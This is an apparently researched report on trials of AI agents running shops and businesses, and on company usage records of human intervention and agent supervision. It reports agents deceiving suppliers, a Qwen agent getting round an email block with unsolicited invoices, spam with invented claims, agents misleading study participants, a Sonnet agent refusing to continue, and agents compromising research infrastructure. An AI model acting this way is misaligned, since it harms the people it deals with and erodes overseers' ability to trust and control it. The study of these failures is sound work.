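The company Andon Labs built the first well-known test of this kind, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). *Vending-Bench* gave each agent a simulated vending machine and $500, and charged it $2 a day. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and arrange restocking. It could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and usually used about 25 million tokens.

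Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging a net worth of $2,218 at the end of its five runs. One person who tried the task for five hours finished with $844. But Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, and on average every model stopped making sales before the end, Sonnet after 102 simulated days, with almost a fifth of the run left. OpenAI's o3-mini often started well, then spent long periods waiting for the next day while the fee used up its money.

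The trouble usually began with a small mistake, such as trying to restock on the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived. In one run, Sonnet decided that the business had failed and announced its closure, rather than checking again later. When the $2 fee continued, it tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI, then refused every automatic prompt to carry on. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier increasingly furious demands about goods that had already arrived, eventually giving one second's notice of legal action. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent recovered after hundreds of useless messages, when it noticed the date on an old email.

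The agents failed because they took the consequences of a mistake they could easily have fixed as proof of something much worse. Full context windows don't explain these breakdowns. Sonnet's sales stopped about 51 simulated days after its memory had filled, and across models the date when memory filled was barely correlated with the date when sales stopped.

### Current results in simulated shops

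Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* starts agents with $500 and scores them on their bank balance at the end of a simulated year. Suppliers may cheat or fail to deliver, and customers demand refunds.

| Model | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
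| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

These are large profits, but Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times as much as the leader. The gap is uncertain because the estimate is a calculation, not a score that people achieved.

Newer models don't always earn more. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Fable recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps, and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. The test does include dishonest suppliers, so some of its suspicions were right, but its score may still understate how well it would run a real shop.

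The profits also came partly from dishonesty, which a score based only on money rewards. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

In a larger simulation, *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) put each of five models in charge of 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, three times each. All 15 runs made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat a program that followed fixed rules for pricing and restocking. It finished with about 309,000 yuan on average, compared with 211,000 for the program and between 92,000 and 148,000 for the other models.

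The agents could keep a run going by correcting errors as they appeared, but they showed little sign of improving with experience. Daily growth was slower near the end than near the beginning in 13 of the 15 runs, although changing conditions may explain some of this. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash made four requests to put more units into the machines than the warehouse held, corrected the order, and made the same four requests five days later.

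### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an AI agent run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes roughly the first month. The agent, called Claudius and running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers through the office chat system. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and also acted as the wholesaler, without telling the agent.

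Claudius lost money. It ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. Employees talked it into giving them discounts and free goods. When one of them questioned the 25% staff discount because nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

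On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When people pointed out that this was impossible, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after noticing that it was April Fool's Day and inventing a meeting in which security said it had all been a joke. The recovery was luck, since it depended on another false belief, and Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

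The December update to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports better results with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had customer records, a web browser and a way to collect payment before ordering, and it could always see what each item had cost. Weeks with losses became rare, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, so their separate effects are unclear. Anthropic says that making Claudius research the price and delivery time before answering a request was especially helpful.

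A supervising agent helped much less. Anthropic made an agent called Seymour Cash the chief executive, and it cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Some mornings, staff found that Seymour and Claudius had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

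Anthropic says the agents still needed "a great deal of human support". People delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and checked every purchase. One employee stopped the agents from agreeing to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, which would have broken a 1958 law. Another told Claudius that it had no authority to hire a security guard, especially at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. The organisers also had to restore Seymour as chief executive after Claudius announced that a member of staff had won the job in an election. Calculating the human time needed per dollar of profit would require a count of the hours people spent on this work, which is not available.

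Anthropic's employees were friendly, but reporters at The Wall Street Journal later persuaded an AI shopkeeper to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Unlike an agent writing a compiler, an agent running a shop has to deal with people who gain from its mistakes.

### A shop and a café with human staff

In 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and a shop in San Francisco on a three-year lease. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock and hired staff. By September, $60,000 was left. Revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGate report quoted by Slashdot. A new gift shop with a human manager might also lose money in its first months, so the loss alone is weak evidence of how well Luna ran the shop.

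*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna handled an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it, and gave the employee only warnings and extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs eventually asked it to search its memory for the policy and reconsider. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

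Staff also correct Luna in ways that nobody records as interventions. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that he sometimes ignores instructions to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave customers unattended. Luna has repeatedly asked him to pick up a loose coaster, which is actually an electrical cover in the floor. He calls Luna a "decent manager", but also says it is almost as if he runs the shop himself and the AI has a checklist.

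Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has a similar arrangement. Its agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. When Mona suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, the staff explained that they would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Yet it also buys coffee beans and files Swedish permit applications, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. These agents can do much of a manager's paperwork, but they rely on the staff for facts that anyone in the room would know.

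### One agent for 24 hours

Bottleneck Labs gave its agents much less human support. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an agent called Saul that received a working iPhone app, a Mac mini, an email address, $350 and the instruction to "Grow this business as much as possible, now." After 24 hours and 1,129 actions, Saul had raised the number of users from 61 to 66, earned nothing and had $250.50 left. The $447 loss in the headline presumably includes the cost of the model.

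Saul made some sensible changes to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to advertise. Anti-bot checks kept it off sites such as Reddit, and login errors hindered its attempts to buy advertisements from Apple and Meta. It then arranged a campaign that paid 50 people to test the app and encouraged them to buy it, which would have made the business look more popular than it was. The campaign cost $99.50, which equals the entire fall in Saul's balance.

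As the deadline approached, Saul's behaviour got worse. It sent unwanted emails to the app's existing testers and changed the price six times in 12 hours, finally making the app free. It also lost three hours when the web browser used up the computer's memory, and never noticed the cause.

Bottleneck Labs was responsible for some of these problems. The bank's system for issuing cards was broken, and the login for a second card had expired. People outside the company also helped, so a count of only the staff's input would be too low. After a bot check stopped Saul from posting in a forum for people with irritable bowel syndrome, the founder of the patient group agreed to post for Saul.

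### Seven agents for 72 hours

The second trial, described in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), gave each of seven models $300, a Mac mini, and 72 hours. They started without a business, and their instruction was "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

| Total for all seven agents | |
| --- | --- |
| Money at the start | $2,100 |
| Money at the end | $1,740.20 |
| Cost of running the models | about $2,800 |
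| Revenue from customers | $0 |
| Emails sent | 2,797 |
| Genuine visitors to their websites | 11 |
| Unsolicited invoices | $12,431 |

Grok 4.5 started a CV-rewriting service. It collected job seekers' email addresses from public discussions and emailed them repeatedly, and one complained of getting about three messages a day. Grok also paid itself $5, which Bottleneck left out of the revenue.

Qwen 3.8 offered to audit strangers' code. When its email provider blocked further messages, it sent 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, through the payment company Stripe, whose emails didn't count towards the provider's limit. Qwen considered whether unsolicited invoices were too aggressive, and decided they were a legitimate sales technique. Bottleneck's staff stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices after people complained.

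Almost all the agents were idle for most of the trial. Muse put itself to sleep for more than 40 hours in a row, over half the time available. Sleeping can make sense while an agent waits for replies, but none of these agents had customers whose replies justified waiting two days.

The agents earned no revenue, so their output was zero and human input per unit of output can't be calculated. They did use up other people's time, almost eight hours in total if each email took its recipient ten seconds to deal with.

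The trial is weak evidence about what agents could earn under better conditions. Three days is very little time to find a product and customers, and a person starting with $300 might well have earned nothing either. Each model ran only once, so the ranking could change if Bottleneck repeated the trial. The instruction named no product or market and put money ahead of everything else. But the spam and the invoices don't depend on the length of the trial, and more time might have produced more of both.

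Andon Labs ran a stricter trial a few months later. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. All 15 businesses lost money, though some found customers. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists one that sold four of its products and lost $177, and another that printed funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503.

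GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service. An agent that did nothing for 77 hours and kept its $1,000 would have beaten every model. Over such a short period, profit mostly measures how little an agent spends, so these results don't show which model would build the best business.

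### The AI Village

The AI Village is a much longer trial, in which agents from several companies work in public with their own computers and a shared chat. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reviews the trial's first nine months. The organisers gave 19 models a total of 16 goals, such as raising money for charity or finding readers for a newsletter. The agents worked for two hours each weekday at first and about four by the end of the year.

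At first, visitors could chat with the agents and helped them a great deal. With that help, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people together for an event in a San Francisco park. The next project was a competition to sell merchandise, in which the agents made $200 in sales. The organisers closed the chat to visitors partway through it. The agents later recruited 39 people for an experiment, though they failed to include a control group, and one agent gained 98 newsletter subscribers in a week.

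A May 2026 headline on the AI Village blog reads "More capable AI, less money raised", and the line below says that human donors help. This fits the earlier pattern. The first $2,000 may have depended more on the people in the chat than on the agents' skill.

Even without visitors, the agents got a new goal every one to four weeks, after 20 to 80 hours of work. Between goals, the organisers tried to step in only when agents gave up or met serious technical problems, but they also had to prevent harm. They stopped agents from misleading the experiment's participants about payment and ethical approval. They also found that Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails, most with invented claims about partnerships or how many people used their games. Only a few dozen got through, because the agents had made up most of the addresses. Tekofsky doesn't give a total number of interventions.

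For one week in December 2025, the organisers told the agents to choose their own goals, which made the trial closer to Szeider's experiment. According to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), the agents began by writing elaborate reports about supposed computer bugs. After an organiser reminded them that most of the problems were their own mistakes, they moved on to building dashboards and a system for managing their memories. AI Digest considers these tools useful, but the agents themselves were the main users. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two and a half days trying to receive one file.

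Working in a group sometimes made mistakes worse. When o3 hallucinated a list of 93 contacts, the other agents treated it as real and they all lost more than eight hours. A single agent was typically about as effective as the whole village. In 2026, Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* described agents still recording false information from one another and basing decisions on it.

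### Which failures come from the model

The worst breakdowns came mostly from weak models. For two weeks, Gemini 2.5 Pro acted as if it were trapped, and it published a plea for help. It was actually clicking in the wrong places. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, kept working through setbacks without signs of distress. o3 repeatedly abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets and hallucinated a phone and a budget, while GPT-5.2 had done neither by the end of 2025. Results in the simulated shops improved too. Every AutoVend run made a profit, whereas the best model in the original Vending-Bench had runs in which it couldn't stock the machine.

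Agents still forget things and lose direction, but in milder ways. Luna forgot its own policy, and Tekofsky found that even the agents of late 2025 often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks. This matters a great deal for an indefinite run, because an agent will eventually finish the obvious tasks.

Poor instructions explain some of the spam. Bottleneck told its agents to make money, with few limits on how. In the AI Village, agents asked to perform acts of kindness sent strangers thank-you emails that some recipients considered spam, so the organisers told them not to send unsolicited messages. A rule like that takes people a few minutes to write and can apply to every later run.

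Instructions don't explain all the dishonesty, however. Qwen considered the objection to its invoices and dismissed it. Tekofsky reports that a review of 109,000 summaries of the Village agents' reasoning found only 64 cases in which an agent stated that it would make something up and then did, though agents also made many false claims with no sign of intending to deceive. Late-2025 agents were generally more truthful than earlier ones, but the Vending-Bench results from September 2026 show that strong models still deceive when it is profitable. Greater ability may also make deception harder to detect.

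Systems built for human users caused other failures. Bot checks, logins and card payments stopped Saul from advertising honestly, and it turned to worse methods. A person could have removed several of these obstacles in minutes. In *A business with nobody at the desk*, a small experiment from Running Unattended, the owner opened the accounts that an AI legally can't, then left the agent to run the business with $100. The business had no revenue on its second day, so access to accounts isn't enough by itself. Better computer skills will probably get newer agents past some technical obstacles, but GPT-6.2 Astra's refusal to accept terms of service was a question of authority, which is harder to solve with skill.

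Inactivity is the hardest failure to diagnose. When Backlund and Petersson removed the $2 daily fee from the original Vending-Bench, GPT-4o mini didn't sell more and often just waited for the next day. Astra's caution, on the other hand, was a good response to how Andon Labs scored the businesses. Whether an idle agent has lost track of its goal or is sensibly avoiding waste depends on what its owner wanted, and in most of these trials the owner had said very little about that.

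None of the trials compared the same business with and without human guidance. A company could do this by opening 20 similar online shops, each run by an agent, and running them all for a year, with only ten of the agents getting an hour of human advice a week. The difference in profit between the two groups would show how much the advice was worth. If the difference grew, that would suggest the agents without advice were gradually getting worse at running their shops.

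## What usage records show about human intervention

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, which both sell agents, published records of how people guide them in ordinary work. In these records, people step in less often than they used to, and agents do more between messages. But when OpenAI's researchers give agents tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the agents finish only about a third of them without help. These figures show how much people intervene, which may be more or less than the agents need.

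### Anthropic's records of Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions. Some come from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish. The rest are single actions by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic can't link those into sessions.

Anthropic divides Claude Code sessions into turns. A turn ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest turns grew. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes, and by early January 2026 that threshold had risen to about 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled.

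Turn length rose smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that better models can't be the whole explanation, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them. That is plausible, but the users and their projects were also changing, and a long turn can produce nothing useful.

Records from Anthropic's own staff are better evidence because they include how often staff stepped in and whether the task succeeded. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude judged which tasks were hard and which had succeeded.

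The amount of work done in a session can vary, however. If the average session produced twice as much in December as in August, interventions per unit of output fell by about 70%. If it produced half as much, they rose by about 20%. Two averages four months apart also don't show whether interventions per session will fall to zero or level off above it.

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

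These trends may have other causes. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some beginners may not have found the setting that changes this. People who dislike supervising agents may also give up long before their 750th session. Still, the two trends together show that counting approvals alone would be misleading, because someone who stops approving actions may be watching just as closely.

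Customers' agents show a similar pattern. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving every step takes too long. The lower figure therefore does not show that complex tasks need less help.

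### Why agents stop and people interrupt

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions by cause. The last column of the table below matches each common cause to the kinds of input in the veterinary clinic's project.

| Who stopped the work | Reason | Share | Kind of input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Specification or judgment of quality |
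| Claude | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Missing facts |
| Claude | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Goal or specification |
| Claude | To request passwords or other access | 12% | Accounts |
| Claude | To get approval before acting | 11% | Approval |
| Person | To supply technical context or corrections | 32% | Missing facts or correction |
| Person | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | Correction |
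| Person | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | None |
| Person | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% | The person's own labour |
| Person | To change the requirements | 5% | Goal or specification |

Some of these stops happen because the agent lacks information. For example, the clinic's agent may ask how the booking page looks on the receptionist's phone because it can't check for itself, although someone could give it access to a test phone. An agent that asks for a password, however, may know exactly what to do, so by the definitions used here it needs an account rather than guidance.

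Other stops are weak evidence that the agent needed human input. An agent that offers a choice between two approaches could often have picked one, and the user might have been happy with either. At least 14% of human interruptions happened because the person had got enough from Claude or wanted to take over, and neither reason suggests that the agent was failing. But when people change the requirements, the agent needs to be told, however capable it is.

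The shares are based on the number of stops and don't account for how long each one took. Suppose typing in a password takes 20 seconds and comparing two designs takes half an hour. In every 100 stops by Claude, the 12 stops for access would take four minutes of human time, while the 35 stops for choices would take 17.5 hours.

On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. This suggests that it has some sense of when it is unsure, but Anthropic warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The table also omits questions Claude didn't ask because it never noticed an error, and those may be the most important ones.

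### Anthropic's later figures

In a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. They presumably spent some of that time waiting or doing something else while Claude worked. Even so, people can intervene less in each session and still spend half their working week with agents, because they start more sessions.

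In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* rated how much of the company's research and development AI does, instead of counting interventions, and reported that Claude leads 26% of the work. The share was under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which defines "leading" as completing most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervise. A task can therefore count as AI-led even if someone watches it throughout.

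IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages for July and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. One copy of Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and another rated the level of automation. Claude was therefore rating its own contribution, and copies of a model tend to make the same errors.

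Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time. If this means the time people still spend, a task that AI took over completely would have no weight, and the index could never show full automation of anything. If it means the time people would need without AI, fully automated tasks would still count, but someone has to estimate that time.

The September figures also show that Anthropic uses little human review when it checks its agents for dangerous behaviour. In August, the agents made over a billion decisions, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Another monitor reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. Only the 50 or so most urgent go to a person. If each takes an hour to read, this is slightly more than one full-time job. These reviewers look for danger and don't judge the quality of the work.

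### OpenAI's first study of its researchers

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, its agents' total running time had been lower than total human working time.

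An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, 3.1 agent-workdays equal 24.8 agent-hours, totaled across all the agents a researcher runs in parallel and any agents those start. The Rundown AI reports that the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day by the time of OpenAI's November study.

These numbers put a rough upper limit on the human time behind each hour an agent runs. If researchers had done nothing all day except look after agents, they would have spent about 19 minutes per agent-hour in mid-August and under 11 minutes when the average was 5.7. The true figures are lower because researchers also do other things. But an agent may run for an hour and produce nothing, and some of the researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November study complained about "AI slop".

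In the same study, 101 respondents answered a hypothetical question about how much of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40%. If that guess is right, six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without, so agents cut the human input needed for the same output by roughly 40%. That is a large saving, but much smaller than 5.7 agent-workdays per person might suggest.

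The September study measured success with an AI system that OpenAI calls an agentic classifier. The classifier examines the record of a task, estimates how long a person would have needed, and looks for evidence of whether the agent succeeded. From January to July, success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths. But in the six months before the study, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention.

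OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. For example, if 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 40 are uncertain, the published success rate will be 67%, though the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Uncertain outcomes are probably more common when success is a matter of judgment, such as whether a proposed experiment was worth running, so the figures may describe work that is easy to check better than research as a whole.

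In the same study, researchers' agents produced more text in every category of research between January and August, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the text. But a decision about what to research next can be short, so that small share could still include important decisions. OpenAI says separately that people set its research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue.

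Agents also replaced some help that people used to give each other. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions. A count of interventions would not include this drop in human help, because nobody in those meetings was guiding an agent.

### Success without intervention

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* study (2026) followed in November. Its main figures, which appear in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), are the shares of tasks that agents complete without human intervention. OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so the figures are not directly comparable with those from September.

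The first two rows below are OpenAI's. The last two come from fitting METR's success curve to them, assuming every task is as long as the midpoint of its range.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

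On these figures, the length of task that agents finish half the time without help grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have grown 3.9-fold. The 80% horizon barely grew because success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. The 80% horizons could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, because two points are very few to fit a curve to and these horizons lie far below the shortest task in either range.

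Success varied widely with the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without intervention at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model for its users).

This variation means the average can improve even if the agents don't. Suppose researchers give agents only these two kinds of task. If a fifth of the tasks are monitoring, the overall success rate is 36%. If monitoring grows to three fifths, the rate rises to 57% with the same agents. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so its figures don't isolate changes in ability.

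The bias could also go the other way. When agents improve, people tend to give them harder tasks, which holds the success rate down. Codex users have become more ambitious. OpenAI found that by May 2026 about 70% of individual users had made at least one request that would take a person more than an hour. The share who had asked for more than eight hours' work was growing fastest, from a low base. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because people can switch from easy three-hour tasks to hard ones.

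To separate the two causes, OpenAI could report the trend for each type and length of task, or recalculate the October average using March's mix of tasks. A better test would give the October agents a sample of the requests from March. The unadjusted figure may be more useful to a company deciding how many people to hire, because learning what to delegate also reduces human input per output.

### Naam's comparison with METR

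Ramez Naam's essay used these records, together with figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, to argue that METR's charts badly mislead people about real work. Naam compared estimates of how long a task can be before agents' success rate falls to 80%. The benchmark trend gives 26.7 hours for the leading model on 1 September. Naam's central estimate for internal work at OpenAI is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter, and the estimate for Google is about 9 minutes, which is 177 times shorter.

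The 12 minutes is close to the 16 that the table above implies, so Naam doesn't seem to have misread OpenAI's data. The 26.7 hours is less certain because it is Naam's estimate of the time horizon METR would find, converted from scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR's working-week horizon is for 50% success, and corresponds to roughly 10 hours at 80%. Using the 10-hour figure, the gap is about 50-fold for OpenAI and 66-fold for Google.

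Naam also made a fairer comparison by matching the models that the companies used internally with estimates for the same models, which shrinks the gaps to 33-fold and 41-fold. The gap looks widest at 80% success. At 50%, METR's 40 hours is about 18 times the 2.2 hours in the table. That is still a very large difference, and several things probably contribute to it.

METR times people who are new to the project, while OpenAI estimates how long its tasks would take a person and may have its own staff in mind. If a task takes an experienced researcher two hours and a newcomer six, OpenAI could list it as a two-hour task and METR as a six-hour one. Errors in METR's human times could add the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated.

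Ordinary research at OpenAI differs from METR's tasks, most of which have automatic scores. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards success, has produced its gains mainly in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. OpenAI's research includes more of that kind of work, and it happens in a huge existing codebase.

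Some requests are impossible for anyone to complete, because the idea is wrong or a machine is down. METR removes most such problems when it designs a test. Impossible requests lower the 80% horizon most, since no agent can complete 80% of requests of any length if more than a fifth of them are impossible. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, excluding them would raise its 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 33. If 30% were, it would rise to about 78 minutes.

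Usage records can understate what an agent can do alone, because people sometimes step in when it doesn't need help. Suppose an agent could finish 70% of two-to-four-hour tasks alone, but researchers step in on a third of runs, chosen regardless of whether it needs help. The records would show that it finished 47% without intervention, almost exactly what OpenAI found for October. This doesn't affect METR's results, because nobody can interrupt its agents.

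No single explanation seems large enough to account for the gap, but their effects multiply. To take invented numbers, if differences in how time is measured account for a factor of 3, errors in METR's times for 2.3 and unnecessary interventions for 2.5, their combined effect is a factor of about 17, nearly the whole gap at 50%. METR's times could just as well be wrong in the direction that widens the gap. The records don't show how much each factor contributes.

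Critics have also suggested to Naam that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. This wouldn't explain a gap between how OpenAI's models perform on a benchmark and how the same models perform in OpenAI's offices. The suggestion is also hard to check, because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

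Naam is right that a 40-hour time horizon doesn't mean an agent will work for a week in a real company without help. OpenAI's figures directly contradict that interpretation, but they don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. Naam's other claim, that internal progress is much slower than the forecasts, depends heavily on using the 80% threshold. At 50%, growth at OpenAI between March and October was somewhat slower than METR's trend, and a modest change in what researchers delegated could account for the difference in either direction.

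### Help given and help needed

People sometimes intervene when the agent would have managed alone, perhaps because they are impatient or nervous, or prefer a different style. This makes agents look more dependent than they are. People also fail to intervene when they should, because they haven't noticed a mistake or have stopped looking. Agents then look less dependent than they are, and usage records can count bad work as an unaided success.

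If people come to trust agents faster than the agents improve, interventions will fall even though the need for them hasn't. There is some evidence against this, since success on the hardest tasks doubled at Anthropic and unaided success rose at OpenAI. But in both cases an AI judged whether the work succeeded, and errors that showed up months later would be missed.

Companies could estimate how many interventions were necessary by replaying sessions from their records. They would take a few thousand sessions in which someone intervened, restore the files to the moment before the person's message, and let the agent continue without it. Experts would then compare the two results without knowing which was which. An intervention would count as unnecessary if the agent did equally well without it. This works for programming, where a harness can restore the files exactly, but less well when the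 agent has done something that can't be undone, such as emailing a customer.

A replay would still leave out human input that was never sent to an agent as a message. If someone spent a month arriving at an idea and two minutes typing it in, the records would show only the two minutes. The researchers OpenAI interviewed credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, although Codex helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

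People also intervene in all the agents at once. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and Fortune (2026) describes an autonomous cyberattack on the company Hugging Face. OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks. A count of interventions per task would probably miss these decisions.

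## How much agent work one person can support

The number of agents one person can look after depends on how long each agent runs before it needs attention and how much attention it then needs. If someone has to check everything the agents produce, that number is limited, however long the agents can work alone. At least one company has already had more agent work than its reviewers could check, and it responded by having people review less.

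### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers worked on this problem long before anyone ran a team of coding agents. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used the name fan-out for the number of robots that one person can operate at once. Applied to agents, their formula is

agents per person = (N + I) / I

where N is how long an agent can work without attention and I is how much attention it then needs. If an agent works for 120 minutes and then needs 10, one person can look after 13 agents. Helping all 13 takes 130 minutes, and by then the first needs help again. That schedule leaves no time for anything else. If the person should be busy only 70% of the time, the number falls to about nine.

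The person needs some slack because agents ask for help at irregular times. The table below comes from a standard queueing calculation in which N and I vary randomly around averages of 120 and 10 minutes, and the person helps one agent at a time.

| Agents | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait for attention | Agents working at any moment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 64% | 11 minutes | 7.7 |
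| 13 | 85% | 24 minutes | 10.1 |
| 20 | 99% | 72 minutes | 11.9 |

With 20 agents, the person almost never gets a break, and each agent that needs help waits over an hour. Going from 13 agents to 20 adds less than two agents' worth of work.

Real supervisors probably do worse than this, because I grows with the number of agents. *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood's 2004 paper on people directing simulated search robots, divides the time a person spends on each robot into four parts: noticing which robot needs help, remembering what it was doing, working out a solution, and giving the command. Giving the command was a minor part. Noticing and remembering should take longer with more robots. If every extra agent adds half a minute to I, the supervisor in the example can support about nine agents instead of 13, even with no slack. Olsen and Wood note that past a certain point, extra robots may even reduce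 the total work done, because they still need attention.

People also use less of N than a machine allows. Olsen and Wood first measured N by putting a robot in a random place with a random goal and timing it until it arrived or got stuck. These measurements were consistently too high. Videotapes showed that people redirected robots early when they saw a dead end coming, and often set shorter goals because they didn't trust the robots to get past small obstacles. Anthropic's usage records suggest that coding agents, too, could probably handle more autonomy than their users give them.

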